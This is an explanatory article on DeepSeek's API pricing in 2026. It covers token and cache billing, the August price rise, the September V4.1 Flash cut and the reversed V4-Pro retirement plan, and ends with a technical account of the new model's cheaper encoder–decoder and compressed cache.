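# DeepSeek V4.1 Flash pricing and the China–US AI price war of September 2026

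## How AI models are priced, and DeepSeek's prices before September 2026

DeepSeek, an artificial intelligence company based in Hangzhou, China, develops large language models and sells access to them. On 10 September 2026 it released V4.1 Flash, a small and fast model, and lowered its prices. At the cheapest hours, new input text cost 15 cents per million tokens and text generated by the model cost 60 cents, according to DataNorth's *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. The rate of "a fraction of a cent per million tokens" reported in Bloomberg's *China's Deepseek Unveils V4.1-Flash Model* (2026) applies only to text that DeepSeek's servers have already processed and stored. The cut reversed only part of a steep price rise made less than four weeks earlier.

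### How providers bill for a model

Most developers who build products on a large model do not run it themselves. They send requests to the provider's computers through an application programming interface (API), and the provider charges for the text sent and received. Providers bill by the token, the unit of text a model reads or writes, which is often a short word or part of one. According to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, the bill is the number of tokens multiplied by the price, and DeepSeek deducts it from the customer's prepaid balance. Since one token costs a tiny fraction of a cent, providers quote prices per million tokens.

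AI providers charge different prices for different kinds of tokens because some cost more to handle. Uncached input (a "cache miss" on DeepSeek's price list) is text that the model must process afresh. Output is the text that the model generates, and it has the highest price. A model can process a long stretch of input in parallel, but it writes one token at a time and has to run its whole computation again for each. Output also includes the reasoning that many models write before they answer. DeepSeek's V4 models reason by default, and since August 2026 developers have been able to set the effort to low, high or max, so the cost of answering the same question can vary considerably.

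Cached input (a "cache hit") is text that the provider has already processed and kept. A model computes intermediate results, called the KV cache, for every token it processes. If the provider stores those results, it can load them the next time the same text arrives and skip most of the computation. DeepSeek has stored them on hard disks since August 2024, which it says cut prices "by another order of magnitude" (*Change Log*, 2026). It applies the discount automatically.

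### Why the cached rate matters to agents

Caching makes little difference when a person asks a chatbot one question, but it matters a great deal for an agent, a program in which a model works through a task in many steps, opening files, running commands and reading the results. The model retains nothing between requests, so at every step the agent's software resends the whole record, from the opening instructions to the latest result, with only a little new material at the end. An agent that works for hours may send the same instructions and source code hundreds of times.

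Nearly all of that input qualifies for the cached rate, as long as the beginning of the record stays the same. The stored results for each token depend on everything before it, so an edit near the top invalidates the cache for the text that follows. *DeepSeek V4 Flash GA Launch* (2026), by the API reseller APIYI, reports a test in which APIYI sent V4-Flash a context of 322,000 tokens twice. The second time, 99.9% of it hit the cache.

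Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and takes 100 steps. Each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, 500 of them written by the model. Over the whole job, the agent sends 11.9 million input tokens, of which 218,000 are new, and the model writes 50,000 tokens. At the rates DeepSeek charged for V4-Flash in the early summer of 2026, the job costs about 8 cents. Without caching, it would cost $1.68. Cached tokens make up 98% of the input, so they account for about two fifths of the bill even though each costs a fiftieth of the normal input rate.

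A single "price per million tokens" also depends on these proportions, because it is a blended price, an average over some mix of cached input, uncached input and output. For the job above, it comes to about two thirds of a cent. *China's DeepSeek Warns of 'Significant' Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* (Xu, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of a blended 12 cents for V4-Flash in July and 35 cents for the larger V4-Pro. The estimate allowed for prices doubling at busy hours, but that explains very little of the eighteenfold gap between the two V4-Flash figures. Goldman must have assumed a mix with far less cached text. Each figure is right for its own mix, and a buyer who runs agents will pay closer to the lower one.

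### Open weights, third-party hosts and Flash models

DeepSeek releases its models with open weights, meaning that it publishes the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone with the hardware can run the model. The V4 files are 160 gigabytes for Flash and 865 gigabytes for Pro, according to *DeepSeek V4* (Willison, 2026), and their MIT licence allows commercial use. Companies known as third-party hosts download the models, run them on their own machines and sell access at prices they set. DeepSeek's API therefore competes with these hosts, and the same model is sold at several prices.

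In the summer of 2026, DeepSeek's own price was usually hard to beat. APIYI, a reseller, sends its customers' requests to DeepSeek first and uses BytePlus and Alibaba Cloud, which resell the model, when DeepSeek lacks capacity. APIYI (2026) wrote in August that these backups cost "noticeably more" and had done so consistently. APIYI has a reason to stress its costs when explaining its prices, but it also benefits from using the cheapest supplier it can find.

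Most developers sell a family of models in several sizes. A Flash model is the smaller, faster and cheaper version, which customers use for high-volume work. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, and V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Flash uses 13 billion and Pro uses 49 billion, and these active parameters largely determine how much computation a token requires. DeepSeek (2026) rated Flash level with Pro on simple agent tasks and close to it in reasoning in its launch announcement, so the Flash price is the relevant one for much routine work.

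### DeepSeek's rates from April to August 2026

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. It changed its rates twice before September, cutting them sharply within days of the launch and raising them sharply in August. The table lists the rates in US dollars per million tokens, in the order cached input, uncached input, output. The last column shows what the 100-step agent job described above would cost at the Flash rates.

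| Date (2026) | Event | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | Agent job on V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | V4 preview released | 0.028 / 0.14 / 0.28 | 0.145 / 1.74 / 3.48 | $0.37 |
| 26 April | Cached rates cut to a tenth; 75% discount on V4-Pro in force | 0.0028 / 0.14 / 0.28 | 0.003625 / 0.435 / 0.87 | $0.08 |
| 22 May | V4-Pro discount declared permanent | no change | no change | $0.08 |
| 31 July | V4-Flash-0731 released | no change | no change | $0.08 |
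| 16 August, off-peak | New price list | 0.007 / 0.22 / 0.66 | 0.022 / 0.66 / 1.98 | $0.16 |
| 16 August, peak | New price list | 0.014 / 0.44 / 1.32 | 0.044 / 1.32 / 3.96 | $0.33 |

The August rates come from DeepSeek's price list as it stood in early September, and the rates in force from 26 April come from an older DeepSeek page for developers. Willison copied the launch-day rates for uncached input and output from DeepSeek's site. The launch-day rates for cached input come from Apidog, which makes tools for API developers. *DeepSeek unveils 1M-context V4 model, open-sources system*, Song's report from launch day, gives 0.2 yuan for cached Flash input, which matches Apidog's 2.8 cents.

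Two days after the launch, DeepSeek announced on X that cached input would cost a tenth of the original price "across the ENTIRE DeepSeek API series" (post reproduced in TechNews, 2026). The other two Flash rates did not change, but the cost of the agent job fell from 37 cents to 8. V4-Pro also received a 75% discount, which brought its cached rate down to a fortieth of the 24 April rate. The Next Web's *DeepSeek cuts V4-Pro prices by 75% and slashes API cache costs* (2026) observed that the cached-input cut favours customers who send similar or repeated requests, as agents in commercial use usually do. The article mistakenly gave V4-Pro's cached rate, $0.145, as its full input price; new input cost twelve times as much.

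DeepSeek first planned to end the V4-Pro discount on 5 May, Reuters reported at the time, and later moved the date to 31 May. On 22 May it announced that the discounted rates would become the standard ones, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Cuts Flagship AI Model Prices by 75% as Funding Round Looms* (2026). Meanwhile, Amazon, Microsoft and several large Chinese cloud companies were raising API prices because computing had become more expensive, according to Zhang in *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*. When Zieminski (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified*, compared DeepSeek's pages with several price trackers on 5 August, some trackers still listed V4-Pro at its launch price, four times the actual rates.

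DeepSeek released V4-Flash-0731, the finished version of the Flash preview, on 31 July. It kept the architecture and size and repeated only the last stage of training, in which a developer shapes a model's behaviour for particular kinds of work. The price stayed at $0.14 for uncached input and $0.28 for output, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. The model was much better at agent work, and on DeepSeek's tests it beat the larger V4-Pro preview by a wide margin. TechCentral.ie's *DeepSeek announces steep price increase due to rising demand* (2026) gives figures from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, which put the average cost of a task at about 3 cents, against $3.15 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. TechCentral.ie also reported a statement by Ollama, a platform for running open-weight models, that no model had ever grown faster there in tokens used. Ollama was adding capacity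 in the United States and Europe.

### The rise of 16 August

On 6 August, less than a week after that release, DeepSeek warned its API customers of a "significant" price increase and advised them to plan their use accordingly. Semafor's *DeepSeek warns of price increase* (2026) contrasted the warning with the price war that DeepSeek had started, in which OpenAI had just cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna. DeepSeek published the new rates on 13 August, along with the finished version of V4-Pro, and they took effect at 16:00 UTC on 16 August, midnight in Beijing.

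DeepSeek now charged half as much during off-peak hours as during peak hours. Peak hours were 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. in Beijing (01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC), which match the two halves of a Chinese office day. In New York they fall between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m., so an American company with ordinary working hours paid the off-peak rate almost all the time. European customers paid the peak rate in the morning. The schedule first applied every day, but from Sunday 23 August DeepSeek charged off-peak rates all weekend, as The Standard reported, which reduced peak hours from 49 a week to 35.

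Even off-peak, V4-Flash cost 2.5 times as much as before for cached input, about 1.6 times as much for uncached input and 2.4 times as much for output. At peak hours, it cost 5, 3.1 and 4.7 times as much, respectively. *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) and most of the other coverage led with the output rate, which rose more than fourfold at peak. V4-Pro's cached-input rate rose the most, about twelvefold at peak, though from less than half a cent. APIYI calculated that a cache hit still saved over 96% of the input price on either model.

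The effect of the August rise depended on the type of work and on which earlier price is used for comparison. The agent job went from 8 cents to 16 off-peak and 33 at peak, still a little less than the 37 cents it would have cost on the day V4 came out, because the August rise did not fully reverse the April cut in cached rates. Customers who pay mainly for output, such as those who have the model write long texts from short instructions, had benefited little from that cut, and V4-Flash had never been so expensive for them. V4-Pro remained well below its launch price on all three rates off-peak, but at peak its output cost more than at launch.

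DeepSeek's change log first lists peak and off-peak rates on 13 August, a month later than several accounts date the peak surcharge. Around the end of June, DeepSeek had emailed customers that V4 prices would double at busy hours once the full version went live, which it expected in mid-July. The Next Web's *DeepSeek breaks China's AI price war with peak-hour surge pricing* (2026) reported the plan, and Xu later wrote as if it had taken effect. But on 5 August Zieminski found that DeepSeek's pricing page still listed the policy as coming "soon". Customers therefore never paid double the old rates, but went straight from one flat price to a higher price list with two levels.

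DeepSeek had varied its prices by time of day before, although The Next Web reported this as the first time. In February 2025 the company cut the price of its V3 model by 50% and its reasoning model R1 by 75% between 12:30 and 8:30 a.m. Beijing time, according to PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Offers Steep Off-Peak Discounts to Spread Out Demand*. Demand was straining its servers then too, and DeepSeek had resumed selling API credit only the day before. It moved customers to the night in 2025 by lowering the night price, but in 2026 it raised both the day and night prices.

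### The reason DeepSeek gave, and the evidence of a shortage

DeepSeek said the new prices were meant "to allocate resources more reasonably" and to encourage users to schedule their tasks around the two price levels. This explains the gap between the day and night prices, but not why the night price also rose. If DeepSeek had only wanted to shift work out of office hours, it could have doubled the day price and left the night price unchanged, as it had planned in June. Raising the price at every hour suggests either that computing power was short around the clock or that DeepSeek wanted more revenue from each token.

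There is good evidence of a shortage, much of it from DeepSeek. When it launched V4 in April, it attributed the high price of the Pro model, up to twelve times that of Flash, to "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut on flagship V4-Pro* (2026). It also warned that V4's throughput, the amount of text its servers could handle in a given time, would suffer until the second half of the year, when Huawei expected to ship its Ascend 950PR systems in quantity, according to Chow and Chen, in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*. DeepSeek expected the Pro price to fall sharply then, but the price went up, which would fit a late or insufficient supply of chips, or demand that had outgrown supply.

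DeepSeek also admitted to several service interruptions in 2026, which it blamed on an imbalance between supply and demand for computing power and on weaknesses in its own systems. One outage on 22 July lasted about four hours, Xu reported. It happened before V4-Flash-0731 brought in its wave of new users.

DeepSeek also limits how many requests an account can have open at once, to 2,500 on Flash and 500 on Pro. Each request counts from when the customer sends it until the answer is complete, and requests above the limit get an error message, according to DeepSeek's *Rate Limit & Isolation*. In January 2025 DeepSeek had promised not to limit its users' requests at all, and Willison (2025), in *DeepSeek API Docs*, knew of no other hosted model without such limits.

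These ceilings are weaker evidence than they may seem. If a request takes 15 seconds, about as long as APIYI's 322,000-token test, a single account can still complete about 10,000 Flash requests a minute, more than most companies will ever need. The same limits were in place on 5 August, before the price rise, and limits of some kind are normal in the industry. They do constrain resellers, who pool many customers' traffic in one account. APIYI responded to the August price list by charging its customers the peak rate at all hours to pay for its backup routes.

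DeepSeek grants higher limits on request at no extra charge. APIYI inferred from this that DeepSeek rations capacity by approval and is limited by its physical supply of chips. The inference is plausible, but a company with spare capacity would also offer large customers free upgrades to win their business. The outages and DeepSeek's own statements are stronger evidence.

Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* describes meeting minutes that put DeepSeek's computing resources at the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. By its own estimate, the company had achieved results comparable to those of the leading US developers with around a twentieth of their computing power. Even with so much new hardware, it could run out of capacity when one of its models became popular worldwide.

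DeepSeek may also have raised prices to improve its finances, though it has not said whether, or how far, this was a reason. It was in the middle of a large funding round and had begun preparing for a stock market listing. Rai noted that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, would for the first time have to weigh investors' expectations against rapid growth and the cost of computing infrastructure. DeepSeek dropped the weekend peak price after only a week, giving up revenue on days when offices are closed. This suggests that congestion was the main reason for having two price levels, but it does little to explain the higher base price.

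The increase reduced DeepSeek's price advantage. V4-Pro was still far cheaper than the most advanced American models, but a million output tokens from V4-Flash now cost $1.32 at peak hours, more than the $1.20 OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Luna, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more*. DeepSeek kept the August rates for V4-Flash for 25 days.

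## What DeepSeek charged for V4.1 Flash from 10 September

DeepSeek's new rates took effect at noon in Beijing (04:00 UTC) on Thursday 10 September 2026. The company had announced them the day before, while still testing the model with a limited group of users, according to 刘 in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续* (2026), a report for a Chinese financial news outlet. The table gives the rates per million tokens, with dollar rates from Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts...* (2026) and off-peak yuan rates from TechNode, an English-language site on Chinese technology.

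| Per million tokens | Off-peak, dollars | Off-peak, yuan | Peak, dollars | Peak, yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | $0.003 | 0.02 | $0.006 | 0.04 |
| Uncached input | $0.15 | 1 | $0.30 | 2 |
| Output | $0.60 | 4 | $1.20 | 8 |

DeepSeek kept the peak hours it had settled on in late August, which cover 35 of the 168 hours in a week. A customer who sends requests evenly throughout the week pays the peak rate on about a fifth of them, and on average pays 21% more than the off-peak rates. The press mostly quoted off-peak prices.

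DeepSeek (2026) retired the older V4-Flash, along with an experimental version that could read images, and temporarily redirected requests for either to V4.1 Flash. It treated anyone who kept using the service as having accepted the new billing. Customers who did not accept it could stop using the service and apply for a refund, according to 于 in *DeepSeek宣布V4 Pro四天后下线，一个更便宜的模型将接班* (2026).

### What costs less than one cent

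Only cached input costs less than one cent per million tokens, at 0.3 cents off-peak and 0.6 cents at peak. Uncached input costs fifty times as much and output two hundred times as much. The "fraction of a cent" in Bloomberg's report therefore refers only to the cached rate.

A customer's average can still fall below one cent if nearly all of the tokens are cached. The blended price is each rate multiplied by that kind of token's share of the total:

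blended price = (cached rate × cached share) + (uncached rate × uncached share) + (output rate × output share)

In the most favourable case, the model writes nothing. If *c* is the cached share of the input, the off-peak average in dollars is then 0.003*c* + 0.15(1 − *c*), or 0.15 − 0.147*c*. This is less than 0.01 only if *c* is greater than 0.14 ÷ 0.147, which is 95.2%. At peak rates, the cached share has to exceed 98.6%.

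Output makes the condition much harder to meet. Even if every input token is cached, the off-peak average passes one cent once output reaches about 1.2% of all tokens, and the peak average does so at about 0.3%. Off-peak, each percentage point of uncached input closes 21% of the gap between the cached input price and one cent, and each percentage point of output closes 85%.

Franzen's simple example of heavy caching is an agent that reads the same 500,000 tokens from the cache in each of 100 requests, for a total of 50 million cached tokens. A fuller version adds 1 million uncached input tokens and 0.5 million output tokens. A developer might use this many tokens by asking 100 separate questions about one large codebase. The first reading of the code would account for half of the uncached input, and each question would add about 5,000 tokens of new material and get an answer of about the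 same length.

At off-peak rates, the cached input costs $0.15, the uncached input $0.15 and the output $0.30. The total is $0.60 for 51.5 million tokens, or 1.17 cents per million. The average is above one cent even though 98% of the input comes from the cache, because output is almost 1% of the tokens and half of the bill.

Some agents do get below the line. The 100-step job priced earlier for V4-Flash, in which the model writes only 500 tokens per step, would cost about 10 cents on V4.1 Flash off-peak, an average of 0.8 cents per million tokens. At peak, the average would be 1.6 cents per million. The next table compares these two jobs with some that don't use the cache.

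| Work | Cached / uncached / output tokens | Average per million, off-peak | Average per million, peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-step agent job | 11.7 million / 218,000 / 50,000 | 0.8 cents | 1.6 cents |
| 100 questions about one body of code | 50 million / 1 million / 500,000 | 1.2 cents | 2.3 cents |
| Short summary of a long document | 0 / 100,000 / 1,000 | 15 cents | 31 cents |
| Long text written from a short instruction | 0 / 1,000 / 5,000 | 53 cents | $1.05 |

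The same price list produces averages that differ by a factor of more than sixty. Buyers need to know their own mix to use the list, and many probably do not. Franzen cites a July 2026 survey by VentureBeat, the technology news site he writes for, of 170 companies with more than 100 employees. Only 47% said they rigorously tracked what they spent on AI computing and what they got for it.

### The cut measured against two earlier price lists

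The September rates were lower than those DeepSeek had charged since 16 August, but higher than those it charged before that date. Here is what each part of the 50-million-token job costs at each set of rates.

| Part of the job | Before 16 August | From 16 August, off-peak | From 10 September, off-peak | From 10 September, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million cached tokens | $0.14 | $0.35 | $0.15 | $0.30 |
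| 1 million uncached tokens | $0.14 | $0.22 | $0.15 | $0.30 |
| 0.5 million output tokens | $0.14 | $0.33 | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| Total in dollars | $0.42 | $0.90 | $0.60 | $1.20 |
| Total in yuan | 3 | 6.25 | 4 | 8 |

Chinese coverage mostly used the August rates as its baseline. 刘 reported a 60% fall in the cached rate, the largest of the cuts. The August off-peak rates for V4-Flash were 0.05 yuan for cached input, 1.5 yuan for uncached input and 4.5 yuan for output. (These amounts are converted from the dollar rates, using the ratio of 66 cents to 4.5 yuan in DeepSeek's V4-Pro prices.) Uncached input therefore fell by 33% and output by only 11%. The percentages are the same at peak, because both lists set the peak rate at twice the off-peak rate.

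Before 16 August, the rates were 0.02, 1 and 2 yuan at all hours, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro正式版API更新* (2026), a notice in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 from three days before the rise. Off-peak input had returned to its old price in yuan, while output cost twice as much.

In dollars, cached and uncached input cost about 7% more in September than at the earlier V4-Flash rates listed in Codersera's *DeepSeek V4-Pro 75% Price Cut Goes Permanent* (2026), and output cost 2.1 times as much. The 7% comes entirely from the exchange rate built into DeepSeek's dollar price list. One yuan on the Chinese list corresponded to 14 cents before the August rise, 14.7 cents after it and 15 cents from September. Because of this change and rounding, customers who paid in dollars got cuts of 57%, 32% and 9%, slightly smaller than the cuts in yuan.

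In September, DeepSeek reversed 95% of August's off-peak increase in the dollar rate for cached input and 88% of the increase for uncached input, but only 16% of the increase for output. Two customers with the same bill in July could therefore end up with quite different ones. For example, the 50-million-token job and the translation of a million tokens of text into a million tokens of another language each cost $0.42 before 16 August. Off-peak, the 50-million-token job cost $0.90 after the August increase and $0.60 from 10 September, while the translation cost $0.88 and then $0.75.

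The cut reversed much less of the earlier increase for companies that work Beijing office hours. The 50-million-token job cost them $0.42 at the flat rate they paid until August, then $1.80 at the peak rate. In September it cost $1.20, still almost three times the original price. Even the cached rate, which DeepSeek had cut the most, was more than twice its old level during those hours.

Some statements about the launch contradict each other because they use different baselines. Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026), published by a company that rents out computing power and sells access to open-weight models, describes V4.1 Flash as cheaper than V4-Flash "on every line". This is true compared with the rates that applied for 25 days in August and September, but V4.1 Flash's dollar prices were higher on every line than the flat rates before that.

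On 26 August, ten days after the rise, the automated price tracker ChangeRadar still listed the old V4-Flash rates as current on its *DeepSeek* page. It also listed the finished V4-Pro at $0.007 for input and $0.014 for output. Those figures match V4-Flash's off-peak and peak rates for cached input, so the tracker had apparently misread the new table. A developer who relied on it would have mistaken DeepSeek's September price cut for an increase.

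These comparisons don't account for the change of model. Yotta Labs reported that V4.1 Flash scored 40 on the Intelligence Index from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 35 for V4-Flash. A customer who paid 60 cents in September for work that had cost 42 cents in July got a better model, but one who had been satisfied with the old model simply paid more. DeepSeek attributed the September price cut to a more efficient design, which it said let it serve more users at lower cost.

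### The same job on larger rival models

In its launch benchmarks, DeepSeek compared V4.1 Flash with much more expensive models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On launch day, Franzen collected the list prices of those two models and of Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The last column of the table shows what the 50-million-token job would cost at those prices.

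| Model | Cached input | Uncached input | Output | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | $0.006 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.30 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $25.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.40 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $34.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $0.50 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $42.50 |

Off-peak, the job costs about 43 times as much on Kimi K3 as on V4.1 Flash, 57 times as much on GPT-5.6 Sol and 71 times as much on Claude Opus 5. At peak, the ratios are half as large. These ratios exclude the fee some providers charge to write text to the cache, which would widen the gap a little.

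Much of the difference comes from the discount for cached input. Moonshot, OpenAI and Anthropic charged a tenth of their normal input rate for it, while DeepSeek charged a fiftieth. If none of the input came from the cache, the job would cost $7.95 on V4.1 Flash off-peak and $267.50 on Claude Opus 5, about 34 times as much. If only cached input were billed, as in Franzen's original calculation, the job would cost $0.15 on V4.1 Flash and $25 on Opus 5, about 167 times as much.

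A provider that offers no discount for cached text can be expensive for this kind of work even when its other rates look low. Yotta Labs sold the retired V4-Flash at 33 cents per million input tokens and 99 cents per million output tokens at all hours, with no separate cached rate. Those prices were exactly halfway between DeepSeek's August off-peak and peak rates for the same model, but the job would cost about $17 at Yotta because it would bill all 51 million input tokens at the full input rate.

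Comparing models by token count also has limits, because different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens and some write much longer reasoning than others. A model that needs three attempts at a task also uses three times the tokens. Even so, V4.1 Flash could use ten times as many tokens of every kind as Claude Opus 5 and still cost about a seventh as much off-peak.

In DeepSeek's own tests, as Yotta Labs lists them, V4.1 Flash did slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol on some tasks and worse on others. It solved 74.2% of the software engineering tasks in DeepSWE, against 73.0% for Sol. It also scored slightly higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 31.2% to Sol's 39.9%. It also trailed on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects, with 36.8% against 44.5%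 when neither model could use tools. A customer with routine programming work could treat the two as interchangeable and choose the cheaper one, but V4.1 Flash is less accurate on harder agent tasks and on questions that depend on what a model has learned.

DeepSeek had a smaller price advantage, or none, over other small, cheap models. Franzen also ranked models by the sum of their uncached input and output rates, which assumes equal quantities of each and no caching. On that measure, V4.1 Flash came to $0.75 off-peak, more than models from Meta ($0.30) and the Chinese company Xiaomi ($0.40). At peak it came to $1.50, slightly more than OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna at $1.40. The ranking omits the cached input rate, which DeepSeek had cut the most.

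### The plan to retire V4-Pro

DeepSeek at first intended the new model to replace its larger one as well. On 9 September it announced that it would send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1 Flash, and bill them at Flash rates, until V4.1 Pro was ready. The next day it postponed the switch to noon Beijing time on Monday 14 September. In an email to API customers, which a user posted on Hacker News as *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)* (lionkor, 2026), DeepSeek said V4.1 Flash had "comprehensively surpassed V4 Pro across all key metrics", naming performance, cost, speed and task completion time. It invited customers to report any problems they found when comparing the two.

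On price alone, the plan was good for V4-Pro customers. In August DeepSeek had charged about three times as much for V4-Pro as for V4-Flash on all three rates. It did not change the V4-Pro rates in September, which stayed at 0.15, 4.5 and 13.5 yuan off-peak, so the gap widened. V4-Pro now cost 7.5 times as much as V4.1 Flash for cached input, 4.5 times as much for uncached input and 3.4 times as much for output. The 50-million-token job cost $2.75 on V4-Pro off-peak and would have cost $0.60 after the switch.

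Enough customers objected, or asked to keep the model, that DeepSeek gave way. At 19:34 Beijing time on 11 September, the Chinese financial outlet 第一财经 reported in a news flash, *DeepSeek：9月14日后将继续提供V4 Pro的API调用服务* (2026), that DeepSeek would continue to offer V4-Pro after 14 September "in response to the needs of users". Billing would stay the same, and DeepSeek would give notice of any later change. The technology news site IT之家 reported the same decision within the hour in *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026). DeepSeek reversed course less than three days before the deadline, so it never carried out the switch.

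The confirmation comes from these reports and from DeepSeek's API documentation, which Yotta Labs quotes as saying that the company had "decided to continue providing API services for DeepSeek V4 Pro". DeepSeek did not correct its launch notice, which in November still contained the original plan with its 14 September date. A developer who read only that page would conclude that V4-Pro was no longer available.

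DeepSeek did not publish the objections, but its benchmark results suggest one of them, because they contradict the claim that V4.1 Flash was better on every measure. V4.1 Flash was well ahead of V4-Pro in programming and agent work, but without tools it scored 36.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 42.7% for V4-Pro. It was also slightly behind on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 90.9% against 92.4%. This fits the difference in size, since V4-Pro has about three times as many parameters in which to store what it learned in training. With tools, V4.1 Flash beat V4-Pro on Humanity's Last Exam by 63.9% to 60.0%. Customers who relied on the model's own knowledge to answer difficult questions therefore had the most to lose.

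Short notice was probably another problem. A company that builds a product on one model usually adjusts its instructions to suit that model and tests the result before customers see it. DeepSeek gave V4-Pro users four days, including a weekend, to repeat that work on a model with a new design. V4-Pro had been out in its finished form for only four weeks. Users could have moved to a third-party host, since V4-Pro's weights are public, but that also takes time, and at Yotta Labs, for example, they would have lost the cached rate.

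By staying with V4-Pro, these customers accepted prices three to seven times higher for each kind of token than DeepSeek had been about to charge them. So at least some of DeepSeek's customers were not choosing by price. DeepSeek also had to keep reserving scarce hardware for the larger model.

### Changes after September

DeepSeek updated the model on 17 October without changing its rates, according to 杨 in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 新版本发布* (2026). V4.1-Flash-1017 replaced the old version under the same model name, so customers didn't have to change anything. DeepSeek said the new version scored higher on benchmarks, produced shorter outputs and finished tasks sooner.

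Shorter output lowers the bill even when the rates stay the same. In the 50-million-token job, output is half of the off-peak cost, so a model that wrote a fifth less would cut the total from $0.60 to $0.54. An agent would save somewhat more, because whatever the model writes at one step becomes input at every later step. These savings counteract the August price rise, whose most lasting increase was on output.

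The October version also removed one reason to stay with V4-Pro. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam without tools rose to 42.6%, matching the larger model, according to DeepSeek figures reported by Yotta Labs. DeepSeek still sold V4-Pro at its existing rates, and by 19 October it had not given a date for V4.1 Pro.

On 13 November DeepSeek opened the functions of its chatbot app to API customers. Developers could switch on a setting that let V4.1 Flash search the web, open links and read uploaded files, with DeepSeek's servers making the calls and adding the results to the model's input. DeepSeek charges for each use of these tools on top of the token rates, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开放“全家桶”应用API* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. The text a search returns is presumably billed as input too. A developer who turns the tools on can therefore pay more for each question even if token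 prices stay the same.

Yotta Labs still listed the September rates on 19 October. The evidence that they stayed in force in the weeks after that is weaker. DeepSeek's list of announcements up to 13 November has no entry for a price change, but it also omits the April cut in cached rates and May's permanent V4-Pro discount.

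## Why V4.1 Flash costs less to run, and whether its price covers the cost

DeepSeek credited the September price cut to V4.1 Flash's design, which it described in a technical report released with the model. The model has 552 billion parameters, almost twice as many as V4-Flash, so it needs more hardware just to load. According to DeepSeek, long agent jobs still cost less to serve because the new model does less computation on input text and stores much less data about it.

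### Reading with half of the model

V4.1 Flash is a mixture-of-experts model, like its predecessor. Each of its 40 layers contains 384 small networks, called experts, and one more that processes every token. All of them take up memory, but each layer uses only six of the 384 for any given token.

V4.1 Flash activates 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. V4-Flash activated 13 billion for both. The difference comes from a structure that DeepSeek calls a causal encoder–decoder.

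In most language models, every input token must pass through every layer, because each layer computes its own part of the KV cache from the previous layer's output. DeepSeek split V4.1 Flash's 40 layers evenly into an encoder and a decoder, and it computes the decoder's long-range cache directly from the encoder's final output. The model can therefore stop after layer 20 on nearly all of the input, though it still runs all 40 layers to generate output.

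DeepSeek still sends the last 128 tokens of each request through the decoder, because every layer also keeps detailed results for the latest 128 tokens, and in the decoder these depend on the layer before. For 100,000 tokens of new input, an ordinary 40-layer model performs 4 million layer computations, one for each token in each layer (100,000 × 40). V4.1 Flash performs 2 million in the encoder and 2,560 in the decoder, almost exactly half as many.

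This lowers the cost of uncached input, but not of output, which needs all 40 layers. It saves little on cached input, which the model has already processed. Judging by active parameters, V4.1 Flash needs about 38% less computation than V4-Flash for each new input token and 23% more for each output token.

### A smaller cache

The KV cache grows with every token the model reads or writes. While a request is running, the cache has to fit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory attached to GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. DeepSeek keeps a copy for later requests on solid-state drives. Earlier DeepSeek models had greatly reduced the computation needed for long texts, which left storage and the time needed to move data between disk and GPU as growing bottlenecks.

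DeepSeek made the cache smaller by having layers share their results and by storing the numbers less precisely. Splitting the model into an encoder and a decoder does not shrink the cache. According to a calculation in *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026), the cache for this type of model in its general form is exactly as large as in an ordinary model with the same number of layers, because every decoder layer still stores its own results.

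Of the 40 layers, 38 can look back over the whole text. Only four of these store results in a cache, and the other 34 reuse an earlier layer's results. DeepSeek calls this method Compressed Sparse Attention 2 (CSA2). V4 merged 4 or 128 tokens into each stored entry, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, vLLM's guide to running the model with its open-source software. V4.1 Flash merges at most two, so it keeps a finer record of the text but for far fewer layers. DeepSeek also stores the main part of the cache in 4 bits per number instead of 8, which alone nearly halves the size of that part.

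The result is 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what V4-Flash needed. The figure follows from the dimensions DeepSeek published. Three of the four storing layers keep one entry for every two tokens, and the fourth keeps one for every token, which makes 2.5 entries per token. An entry consists of 512 numbers that represent the text and 128 that serve as an index for finding relevant passages. At 4 bits per number, plus the scaling factors the format requires, these take up 288 and 68 bytes:

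2.5 × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes

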